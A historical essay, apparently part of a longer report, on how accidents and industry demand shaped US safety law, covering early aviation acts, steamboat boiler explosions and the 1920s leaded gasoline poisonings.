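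Herbert Hoover began urging federal regulation of aviation when he became Secretary of Commerce in March 1921. By April he had helped organize a committee of military and civilian officials, which proposed an aeronautics office in his department. *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011), a history of aviation policy between the wars, describes how Hoover also met manufacturers that summer to work out what they wanted. He believed that government should help an industry organize itself and avoid giving it orders where possible. In December he said that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, calls this hyperbole, which Hoover probably offered casually to liven up a congressman's speech. Lee agrees, though, that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules.

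Congress took another four years to pass a law regulating flying. *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* blames the failure of several bills on indifference, ego, suspicion and ineptness. Many politicians distrusted aircraft makers because of their dismal production record in the war. Defenders of states' rights objected to federal control of flights within a single state. Some members of Congress wanted one department for all aviation, military and civil, and would not accept anything less. The manufacturers distrusted one another and seldom lobbied together, and Hoover offended important congressmen by mishandling the drafting of a bill.

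Events in 1925 ended the deadlock. In February Congress passed the Kelly Act, which let the Post Office hire private companies to carry air mail. That drew in large investors, who had money to protect. Then in September the Navy airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm, and a Navy seaplane went missing on its way to Hawaii. General William "Billy" Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the administration of criminal neglect. President Calvin Coolidge had him court-martialed.

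Coolidge also expected trouble from a House committee under Florian Lampert, which seemed likely to recommend the single aviation department that Mitchell wanted. He asked an old college friend, the banker Dwight Morrow, to lead a board of inquiry. The board heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers. (Downs lists Wilbur Wright as one, but Wilbur died in 1912, so this must have been Orville.) According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, the board reported two weeks before Lampert's committee, as Coolidge had intended. It recommended keeping military and civil aviation separate and having the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft.

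The Senate passed a bill in December 1925. The House passed a stronger version on 12 April 1926, which covered flights within a state and included criminal penalties. The compromise dropped the criminal penalties and limited federal licensing to interstate and foreign flying, though everyone using the airways had to follow the traffic rules. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May. On 31 December William MacCracken, the lawyer who had drafted much of the House bill and now ran the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch, issued the first regulations. Aircraft in interstate commerce needed licenses, as did their pilots and mechanics, and anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine.

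### Did deaths or business bring the law?

By then more than 18 years had passed since the crash at Fort Myer. If deaths alone had forced Congress to act, it would more likely have done so in 1920 or 1921, when the mail service was losing about one person a month, than when the service was down to one death a year. No civilian crash prompted the law either. The loss of the Shenandoah did matter, but the law didn't apply to Navy airships. Mitchell's use of the accident worried Coolidge and gave him a reason to settle aviation policy before his opponents could. This created a policy window, a chance to pass a remedy that had been ready for years.

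The better explanation is that the industry asked for the law. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, today's regulator, Coolidge signed the act at the urging of industry leaders who thought the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action (FAA 2012). Johnson shows that they thought so because most Americans saw flying as an exciting and dangerous spectacle, and dozens of attempts to start a passenger service had failed. The established companies also stood to gain if licensing drove out traveling pilots who couldn't pass an inspection.

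There is less evidence about insurers. Downs lists a lack of liability insurance among the early airlines' problems, along with poor aircraft, a lack of airports and a skeptical public. Insurers may well have wanted inspected aircraft and licensed pilots before they took on such risks, but he doesn't describe any insurer asking for a law. Much of the investors' money came in after the Kelly Act had offered mail revenue but before the safety law existed, so fear of crashes had not kept all of them away.

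These explanations overlap, because deaths were a large part of what frightened passengers. The Post Office could lose pilots without losing customers, because its customers only sent letters by air, but airlines needed people to board. Deaths that Congress had tolerated for years became a commercial problem once companies wanted to sell seats, and those companies then asked for rules that applied to everyone. But industry demand wasn't enough by itself, since Hoover didn't get his law in 1922 despite it.

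### The Army flies the mail, 1934

In February 1934 the deaths of Army airmen assigned to the air mail caused a national outcry within days. In 1933 a Senate committee led by Hugo Black of Alabama had begun investigating how the previous administration awarded mail contracts. It found that a few large companies had divided the routes among themselves at meetings with postal officials. On 9 February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt canceled every contract, effective in ten days, and told the Army Air Corps to carry the mail. James Farley, the Postmaster General, had advised him to let the airlines keep carrying it until they could bid again.

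The Air Corps was not ready. Its pilots had little experience flying at night or by instruments. American Heritage's *Barnstorming The U.S. Mail* describes mechanics tearing seats out of fighters and observation planes to make room for mail sacks. One pilot's seat was so loose that he held on to the cockpit with one arm most of the way from Georgia to Florida. Three airmen died in snow and fog on 16 February while practicing. Three more died in the first week of operations, and another four in early March.

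Eddie Rickenbacker, the war ace, called the Army's mail flights "legalized murder". The House debated the deaths for six hours. On 10 March Roosevelt summoned General Benjamin Foulois, the head of the Air Corps, and asked him, "General, when are these air mail killings going to stop?" Foulois halted the flights the next day and resumed them on 19 March with fewer routes and stricter rules about weather. Airlines started taking back the routes in May, and by the time the Army flew its last mail on 1 June, 13 airmen had died.

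The number of deaths doesn't explain the outcry. Fifteen people had died in the mail service in 1920 without a similar reaction. The Air Corps also regularly lost men in crashes, with 46 deaths in 1933 and 54 in 1934. Most of the 1934 deaths had nothing to do with the mail, and only five of the 13 airmen died on flights carrying mail.

A better explanation is that everyone could name the decision that had caused the 1934 deaths. In 1920 a pilot who flew into a hill in fog had taken a job he knew was dangerous, in a service that was still working out its methods. In 1934 the airlines had been flying the same routes with modern aircraft, radios and trained crews until the night before the Army took over. On that last night Rickenbacker and Jack Frye, an airline executive, showed what the airlines could do by flying mail from Los Angeles to Newark in a new Douglas transport in just over 13 hours.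 People can accept deaths as part of progress when nobody knows a safer way, but in 1934 the President had just canceled a safer service that already existed.

Opponents had strong reasons to press the point. Rickenbacker was a vice president of an airline that had lost its contracts, and Charles Lindbergh, who also protested, was a paid adviser to another. Newspapers hostile to Roosevelt's New Deal covered the crashes at length. The coverage of another crash that week suggests how much politics mattered. On 9 March, when the Army's toll reached ten, an American Airlines plane crashed and killed four people. No politician had ordered that flight, and the press hardly noticed the crash.

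Roosevelt responded quickly mainly because he was reversing his own order and didn't need Congress. The Air Mail Act that Congress passed in June largely concerned competitive bidding and the breakup of aviation holding companies. It did little for safety and may have made regulation worse. It left three agencies with overlapping authority over the airlines, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*.

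### A senator's death and the act of 1938

The Commerce Department was supposed to both regulate the airline industry and promote it. For years it investigated fatal crashes in private and kept its findings secret to protect airlines from bad publicity. That began to change after 31 March 1931, when a Fokker airliner lost a wing and crashed in Kansas, killing everyone on board, including Knute Rockne, the football coach at Notre Dame. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, intense public interest forced the department to release its findings. Officials blamed the design and banned the model from carrying passengers until the maker corrected it. The department still seems to have kept its findings secret in most cases, though, because TIME reported in 1935 that publication had become mandatory only the year before.

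On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) plane bound for Kansas City came down in fog near Atlanta, Missouri, at about 3:30 a.m. The crash killed five people, among them Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico, and seriously injured eight. The Bureau of Air Commerce's *Report of the Accident Board* says that investigators questioned 59 witnesses. It also records faults on the airline's side. The Department of Commerce had no record that the pilot had taken the medical examination due in February, and the co-pilot lacked the rating for scheduled airline service.

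TWA blamed the Bureau, the Commerce Department's renamed aviation office. Frye, by then the airline's president, told a Senate committee that the radio beam at Kansas City had been off while the plane was trying to find the airport, and that the accident might not have happened if the beam had been working. If he was right, the Bureau had investigated a crash that its own equipment helped to cause. According to Downs, this conflict of interest is why the government later created a separate body to investigate accidents.

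Cutting's colleagues had opened an inquiry under Senator Royal Copeland, and TIME's *Safety Search* reports on its first public hearings, in February 1936. One investigator had stopped for weather data at a government post in Virginia and found the observer away. The observer's wife told him, "I reckon from where I'm sitting it's cloudy." Jay Mount, who had been in charge of maintaining the airways, testified that a light meaning "danger" at one field meant "safety" at another. He said the Bureau fired him after he told the committee.

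Another Senate investigator, Charles Dolan, accused the Bureau of breaking its own regulations, but he also said that American air transport was five times safer than in 1927. His statement is the closest thing to evidence that the 1926 act worked, though he gave most of the credit to the airlines, which had spent heavily on safety equipment while losing money. The act was binding, and flying became safer under it, but nobody at the hearings could say how much of the improvement came from licensing and beacons and how much from better airplanes.

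The committee issued a preliminary report in June 1936. Five major crashes occurred in two months the following winter, and the Commerce Department called some 200 aviation leaders to Washington to look for the causes. TIME's *Crash of the Week* describes them as baffled and "scared for their own skins". Copeland reported to the Senate again in March 1938, in *Safety in the air*, and Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act that June, a little over three years after Cutting's death.

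The crashes kept the subject before Congress, but the airlines had again asked for a law themselves, hoping to replace the overlapping agencies with a single set of rules. Johnson adds that Roosevelt worked behind the scenes to shape the bill and get it passed. The act put civil aviation under an independent agency that could license pilots, approve aircraft and control air traffic. The agency could also decide which airlines flew a route and what they charged, which protected established airlines from new competitors as well as protecting passengers from unsafe airlines.

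## Steamboat boiler explosions, 1816 to 1852

In 1838, Congress passed the first federal safety law for any technology. It applied to steamboats, whose boilers had been exploding since about 1816. The law did little good, and in 1852 Congress passed a much stronger one. Economists have since estimated how many miles people traveled by steamboat, so we can compare deaths per mile before and after each law.

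### How a boiler failed

Most of the explosions happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, then called the western rivers. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008), a thesis on steamboat inspection, describes the boilers used there as iron cylinders up to 40 feet long. Hot gases from a fire passed under the cylinder and then through flues, wide tubes that ran through the water inside. As long as water covered the flues, it carried heat away and kept the iron from overheating. On a western boat the water usually stood only an inch above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive.

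*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks. This was probably because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did. At a landing the crew usually kept up steam to save time. The water boiled away and exposed the tops of the flues, which grew red hot and weak. The steam could then crush a flue or tear open the shell.

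Most of the energy in a boiler explosion came from the water. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, so when a boiler split, much of it turned to steam at once. Bernhardt estimates that a typical western boiler held as much energy as about 300 pounds of dynamite.

Besides low water, mud and mineral scale from the rivers were a danger because they could coat the plates and keep the water from cooling them. The plates were a quarter of an inch thick or less, and the sides of some boilers visibly moved in and out as the engine ran. Some makers used cast iron where they needed stronger wrought iron, or sold poor iron under a false stamp. Every boiler had a safety valve to let out steam when the pressure rose too high, but engineers often disabled it.

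Engineers wanted extra steam in reserve because a boat that lost power in a swift current could hit rocks or another boat. Bernhardt writes that such accidents drowned many more passengers than explosions killed. Captains also raced, often because bored passengers urged them to. In 1830 one man reported that a captain had jumped on his safety valve and sworn to "beat her, or else blow up".

Safety also cost money. A safety device could cost $150 or more, and a skilled engineer was more expensive to hire than a beginner, who might have trained for only three months.

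### Counts of the dead

The historian John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* made the explosions well known to historians of regulation. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who saw the steamboat Knoxville explode at New Orleans in December 1850, sent the federal Commissioner of Patents his own count of 2,563 people killed in 233 explosions between 1818 and 1848. David Denault, one of Langlois's co-authors, later checked the records and found 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period. Langlois and colleagues also cite Louis Hunter, a historian of the western steamboat, who estimated about 3,270 deaths from 1816 to 1848. Hunter also estimated that steamboat accidents of every kind, including fires, collisions and sinkings, killed at most 7,000 people between 1807 and 1853.

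### Early bills and the Franklin Institute

Some of the right remedies were known early. By 1824 a committee in Philadelphia had recommended pressure-testing boilers and fitting each with a second safety valve, locked to prevent tampering. The city passed this advice to the state legislature, which ignored it, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. But a state could regulate only travel within its borders, and a boat on the lower Mississippi might pass through ten states.

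In 1824 the Aetna exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A House bill proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but it failed soon after leaving committee. A ban might have left much of the problem unsolved, because before 1832 low-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, had injured more people than high-pressure ones.

The Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing 40 people according to Bernhardt and about 60 according to Langlois and colleagues. The House then told the Treasury to investigate. Customs officers tried to collect facts from the boats, but many owners were evasive. In 1831, one officer repeatedly visited a steamboat in New York harbor and found the captain absent or unwell every time. An 1832 bill also failed. It would have paid for federal inspections and forbidden crews to build up steam at a landing without enough water in the boiler.

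The Treasury also gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, experimented on boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved a common belief that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

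Another popular theory was that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam would flash into vapor and burst it. The team found that adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. They also examined the gauge cocks, small taps at different heights that engineers opened to see whether water or steam came out. According to Burke, as quoted in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a mariners' forum thread, the taps did not show the true water level, and a clean glass tube was much more reliable.

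These findings influenced the law of 1838, but few people on the rivers heard about them. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and it was not until 1849 that the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a printing of 10,000. Even then some engineers weren't interested. Haldeman wrote that on the day the Knoxville exploded, her engineer had refused to buy a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. (The pamphlet's author was selling a safety device, so the engineer may have had some excuse.)

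### The Moselle and the Act of 1838

Presidents Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren both asked Congress to act, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838. On 25 April the Moselle stopped just above Cincinnati to pick up a group of immigrants, and its boilers exploded as it pulled away (Invention & Technology, 2012). Langlois and colleagues put the toll at 151. The House then moved quickly, and the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July, ten weeks after the explosion.

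The Act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. An owner applied to a federal judge, who appointed an inspector, and the owner then paid the inspector $5. The inspector had to give his opinion on whether the boiler was sound, but the Act specified no method for determining this. An inspector who often failed boilers could expect less work. Even an honest inspector would miss most weaknesses in a visual inspection.

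The Act relied mainly on punishment after an explosion. Anyone on board whose negligence killed a passenger could get up to ten years' hard labor. If a victim sued, the court had to presume that the owner or crew had been negligent unless they showed otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't afford to pay damages. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports nine convictions, mostly punished by fines. The threat of prison can't have made engineers much more careful, because they worked beside the boiler and would probably die if it exploded.

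One of the Act's few practical rules required captains to open the safety valve at landings to keep the pressure down. This did not prevent low water in the boiler, because the escaping steam used up water that the pump could not replace until the boat moved again.

The Moselle explosion therefore produced a weak law on this report's scale. Ignorance of the causes only partly explains this, because Congress had known about the Franklin Institute's work for two years. Politics explains more, since Democrats, who controlled the White House, tended to prefer penalties after an accident over officials with the power to give orders beforehand. The bill let Congress respond to a disaster without hiring inspectors or telling owners how to build boilers.

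### The Act of 1852

Complaints about the law began almost immediately. A bill in the Congress of 1843 to 1845, preserved in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, proposed an inspector independent of the boiler makers and a pressure test for every boiler. Congress did not adopt that system until 30 August 1852.

*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, says that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. That toll is hard to believe if it counts only boiler explosions, because most of them happened on the western rivers, where the figures of Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths in all of 1852. The Waterways Journal gives more than 700 as the toll of steamboat disasters from 1847 to 1852. That is too low, since explosions on the western rivers alone killed about 1,050 people in those years.

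Western owners wanted inspection changed, while eastern owners tended to oppose the bill. Owners and other businessmen also pushed for the government to license engineers. A careful owner who paid for a good engineer had to compete with owners who hired cheap ones, and licensing would require all of them to pay for good ones. In return for accepting the new rules, owners got rid of the presumption that an explosion proved negligence.

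The text that the U.S. Congress approved differed from the earlier Act on almost every important point:

| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Chosen by a judge when an owner applied | Local inspectors under nine supervisors appointed by the President |
| Inspectors' pay | $5 from the owner for each inspection | A salary from the Treasury |
| Boiler test | None | A yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times working pressure |
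| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire skilled ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them every year |
| Low water | No rule on the pump or water level | A reliable supply even when stopped, with water at least four inches above the flues |
| Boats covered | Steam vessels generally | Passenger steamers, except ferries, tugs and some others |

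For the pressure test, inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more. Cold water stores very little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding. Langlois and colleagues think this test did more than any other part of the law to reduce explosions.

They also write that the government took over the cost of inspection, but under the Act owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat. The important change was that this money now went to the Treasury instead of the inspector. An inspector who took any other payment lost his job and could go to prison. Anyone who tampered with a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison, whether or not the boiler exploded. Licensed engineers had to report defects and serious accidents or lose their licenses.

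Enforcement was poor at first. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most steamboats in the New York district still did not meet the requirements and that inspectors had been too easy on the owners. The district's chief inspector replied that his men had done all they could and pointed out that the law exempted many vessels. Bernhardt found letters from 1853 describing boats on the western rivers that ran at 175 to 200 pounds of pressure, higher than the 165 pounds at which inspectors tested a standard boiler.

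The Treasury also backed at least one safety device that apparently worked badly. The Act required pieces of soft metal that would melt and let out steam if a boiler got too hot. By 1855 the department had put a device based on this principle, the Evans Safety Guard, on hundreds of steamboats. Engineers hated it, and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended its use.

### Deaths per mile before and after

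Langlois and colleagues estimate traffic on the western rivers in person-miles, so that ten people who travel 100 miles count as 1,000. Combining these estimates with their accident rates gives the following figures for boiler explosions:

| Years | Federal law in force | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | None until October 1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
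| 1839–52 | Act of 1838 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

The death rate fell by more than two-thirds after 1852. There were far fewer explosions, but each still killed about 12 people on average.

Travel had also become much safer around 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the first Act once they allowed for the long-term improvement in safety. After that early drop, the explosion rate hardly changed until 1852, and the death rate was higher from 1845 to 1852 than from 1839 to 1844.

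The second Act seems to have reduced explosions. The rates the economists projected from the earlier trend imply about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. No other date they tested fitted the drop better, and they found no significant change starting in 1848 or 1850.

New equipment probably accounts for some of the improvement. Just before 1852, many boats added a "doctor", a separate pump that kept supplying the boiler with water while the boat was stopped. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends became common at about the same time. Bernhardt cites Denault's 1993 dissertation in doubting that inspection helped at all, but Denault co-wrote the 1994 paper that found the law had helped. The law's effect may have weakened over time. Explosions killed 20 people in 1856 and 137 in 1859, and by 1860 the explosion rate was closer to the rate the economists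 projected without the law.

### The case against regulation

Opponents of federal rules, most of them Democrats, argued that the Constitution protected an owner's property and that the government should not tell him how to run it. Some people also doubted that the federal government should do such work at all. But the Supreme Court had ruled in *Gibbons v. Ogden* in 1824 that Congress's power over interstate commerce included navigation, and the failure of the state laws showed why that power was needed. Accident statistics can't settle whether an owner's rights should include running a dangerous boiler with passengers on board, because that is a moral question.

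A more practical argument was that owners would make their boats safe out of self-interest, because an explosion destroyed a valuable boat. William Redfield, a steamboat agent, warned that regulation would do more harm than good by relieving owners of responsibility. The record gives this argument some support. Explosions per mile fell by more than half before Congress passed an effective law, as builders improved their machines and fewer boats had many part-owners. An owner with a large share had more reason to supervise the crew.

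But owners' self-interest improved safety only slowly. Owners lost the boat in an explosion, but they rarely had to pay for the deaths. The remedies that the Philadelphia committee had recommended by 1824 were still not standard in 1852. Owners would not have asked the government to license their engineers if self-interest had been enough.

Steamboats provided cheap transport that opened the West to settlers and trade, and Hunter himself thought the death toll was not excessive given these benefits. The benefits were real, but this acceptable-cost argument assumes that safety rules would have deprived the country of much of that transport. Traffic on the western rivers grew by more than a third between 1852 and 1860, while the death rate fell. Inspection fees were at most $35 a year, though repairs and better equipment must have cost owners more.

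### The Sultana

On 27 April 1865 the Sultana, badly overloaded with Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons, exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, another mariners' forum thread, quotes an article saying that the explosion probably killed more people than the Titanic's sinking, though estimates of the toll vary by hundreds.

Design World says that the water in the boilers was too low and that the heavy load made the boat sway, so water splashed onto overheated iron and the sudden steam raised the pressure. The splashing explanation resembles the flash theory that Bache's team had rejected, so it may be wrong. Low water could have weakened the boilers without any splashing. The article also says there were no uniform boiler regulations then, but the 1852 Act had been in force for 12 years.

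A boiler that passed its yearly test could still explode if the engineer later let the water fall too low. The Act fined engineers for this, but an inspector would usually learn of it only afterwards. Overcrowding was a similar problem. On voyages of 500 miles or more, a boat's certificate limited the number of deck passengers. The main penalty for exceeding that limit was the fare plus $10 for each extra passenger, which someone had to sue to collect.

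In a later steamboat act, Congress banned boiler pressures above 150 pounds and required extra safety valves. Neither measure would have limited the number of people on board.

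## Leaded gasoline and the poisoned workers of 1924

The cause of death was obvious when a steamboat's boiler burst, but lead from car exhaust harmed people slowly, and most of them never knew. The pure additive, however, poisoned factory workers quickly, and several died violently insane less than two years after leaded gasoline went on sale. Their deaths started a national argument about whether the exhaust was dangerous too.

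### Why companies put lead in gasoline

A gasoline engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Squeezing harder gets more work out of the fuel, but it also made 1920s gasoline burn much too fast, which drivers heard as a "knock". Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, described his search for a cure in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Iodine stopped the knock at about 3 percent of the fuel and aniline at about 2 percent, but he couldn't get enough of either. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, carbon and hydrogen, worked at about one-thirteenth of 1 percent.

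The additive was also cheap. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to Kovarik's *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (2005). In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the work under Kettering, calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year. Sales began that February. General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon became partners in the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the product as "Ethyl", leaving "lead" out of the name.

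The additive can poison people in two ways. The pure liquid dissolves in fat, so it enters the body through the skin as well as the lungs. It attacks the brain, causing tremors, hallucinations and mania. Midgley said that his plant had monitored its men for the signs of ordinary lead poisoning, which appeared only after a man was seriously ill. When the additive burns in an engine, most of the lead eventually leaves the tailpipe as fine particles. People breathe these in or swallow them with dust, and the lead builds up in their bodies over years.

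### Deaths at three plants

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that making the compound had already caused "several very serious cases of lead poisoning", and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that a director at the service advised against a study because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for data. Midgley admitted to the Surgeon General that the companies had no experimental data, yet they were confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

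Workers began dying at two plants before the famous accident. Two men died in April 1924 at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio. Others died at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. Kovarik counts seven deaths at the two plants between September 1923 and the fall of 1924.

In September 1924 DuPont engineers visited the new plant at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in Elizabeth, New Jersey, and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". Five of the plant's 49 workers died between 26 and 30 October, and another 35 fell ill. The earlier deaths were precursors, and DuPont and Standard Oil had less excuse for missing them than the airlines did in 1974, because the two companies were business partners and DuPont's engineers had inspected the plant.

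The exact number of deaths is unknown. Rosner and Markowitz give five at Bayway, at least two at Dayton and four at Deepwater, but note that the New York Times later reported eight at Deepwater. Kovarik gives seven at Bayway and ten at Deepwater. The total is therefore about 11 to 19. Some of the Deepwater deaths probably came after those at Bayway, since DuPont's manager said that deaths had forced the company to close a newly built plant at Deepwater, which reopened only in March 1925.

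### Bans and a halt in sales

Standard Oil at first said as little as possible. A company doctor told the New York Times that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest", and a supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. The papers ran stories about "looney gas" day after day. On 30 October Midgley washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters and blamed the poisonings on workers who ignored instructions. About a year earlier, he had gone to Florida to recover from his own lead poisoning. The county prosecutor thought that many of the workers had not known the danger, but a grand jury investigation ended in February 1925 without charges.

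New Jersey closed the Bayway plant in early November. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the sale of leaded gasoline. These binding rules came quickly, but most were short-lived. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. But Yandell Henderson (1925), a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gases, complained in a letter that New York State's Public Health Council had "virtually" approved sales by 2 February 1925.

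The federal Bureau of Mines had been testing exhaust on animals with money from General Motors. The bureau's contract gave the Ethyl Corporation the right to approve anything the bureau published. About a day after the fifth death, the bureau announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on lead poisoning, pointed out that the experimenters had ventilated the cages well and had not let dust collect in them.

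In an editorial on 28 November, the Times argued that five deaths were no reason to give up the large economic gain from leaded gasoline, and that nobody wanted to stop building airplanes, "though every flight is at some risk of life". The comparison applied to the factory workers if they had been told the risk, but not to people walking down a street full of cars.

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales on 5 May 1925, after selling about 300 million gallons, according to *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). Rosner and Markowitz say the company announced the halt at the end of the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May. The earlier date is more likely, because DuPont's manager told the conference that production had stopped at the start of May.

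### The conference of May 1925

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming opened the conference by explaining that no federal law let him control the shipment of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Henderson replied that the law would already have protected the public if gasoline were a food. He proposed asking Congress for similar powers over other substances.

The companies argued that the country needed their product. Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl, called it an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline that year and 15 billion the next, and said that better engines could get at least 50 percent more work from each gallon. The companies' claim that only lead could make this possible was false. Kovarik shows that Midgley and Kettering had studied alcohol as an antiknock fuel for years, and that Standard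 Oil sold a successful blend with benzol, a coal product. But alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel, so the companies could truthfully have said that lead was cheaper and more convenient.

They also argued that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Howard said that for months his staff had regularly used their bare hands to wring out wicks soaked in the pure liquid, apparently without getting sick. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist who worked for the companies, had examined 30 men exposed to leaded gasoline or its exhaust, most of them for two years, and found no lead poisoning. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department thought that 27 months of sales should have produced some cases if leaded gasoline were harmful. He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which the public didn't know. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, was not a paid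 consultant to Ethyl, and he also said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban.

The critics answered that a slow poison would produce this lack of cases at first. Henderson told the conference that many printers and painters already carried about as much lead as their bodies could tolerate, so a little more from the street could make them ill. The month before, in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed. Hamilton doubted that any precaution could protect the public. A company could make its own plant safer, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?"

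Henderson was sometimes wrong. He had told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" in passersby, which was hardly possible with so little of the compound in the fuel. Such claims made it easier to dismiss his better argument about gradual poisoning.

The underlying disagreement in these disputes was about the burden of proof. Henderson complained in a letter that the authorities had never banned anything "until it was proved to have killed a number of people". He wanted manufacturers to prove a substance harmless before they sold it. Most of the health officials thought it unfair to ban a product without strong evidence that it hurt people.

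A reasonable objection to Henderson's rule is that nobody can prove anything completely harmless. Hayhurst made a version of it in private, telling a colleague that he quite agreed lead had no business in the human body, but that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions", since the same argument would apply to gasoline itself. But lead was already a well-known cumulative poison, and other antiknock fuels existed, so asking the companies for evidence was much fairer here than it would be for most new products. Putting the burden of proof on the critics meant they could get their evidence only by letting the exposure happen.

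### A study of 252 men

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts, and he chose seven. They had about seven months. Investigators examined 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
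| Workers in two factories with serious lead dust | 61 |

The committee reported on 17 January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline" if suitable regulations controlled its sale and use. Howell and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and warned that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually cause chronic disease. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members thought the study "half baked". The committee urged Congress to fund further research under the Surgeon General.

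The committee's study included no children, who turned out to be the main victims. The committee also relied on an Ethyl test that could not find 70 percent of the fuel's lead in the exhaust, and assumed that the missing lead had stayed in the engine. One member used this result to make a "very tentative" estimate of lead in street air. But an engine can't keep storing lead indefinitely, and independent measurements in the 1960s found far higher levels than he had estimated.

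Production resumed later in 1926. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* proposed rules that states could adopt if they chose. Congress did not fund the follow-up research, so the Ethyl Corporation paid for it and Kehoe carried it out.

The factories became safer. The companies installed ventilation and machinery that kept workers away from the liquid, and they stopped supplying filling stations with the concentrated fluid, which attendants had sometimes splashed on themselves. At Dayton, Kehoe counted 18 mild or suspected poisonings and no deaths among about 100 men between August 1924 and the conference. These figures come from the industry and cover a short period, but the improvement is plausible because the companies had removed the main sources of exposure.

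The response therefore dealt with the factory hazard that had put men in straitjackets, but not with the exhaust. The committee wrote that the deaths "threw no direct light" on the use of the fuel. This was logically correct, because they were a direct warning about factory work but only an indirect one about exhaust. But making the plants safer also ended the accidents that had kept the subject in the newspapers. Sales then grew until nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

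### Kehoe's threshold

For the next 40 years, Kehoe did much of the research that doctors relied on. He reasoned that everyone has some lead in the body from food and water, and that the body gets rid of it about as fast as it comes in. He believed that lead did no harm below a certain level and that the public was far below it. He set that level at 80 micrograms per deciliter (a tenth of a liter) of blood for adults and 60 for children.

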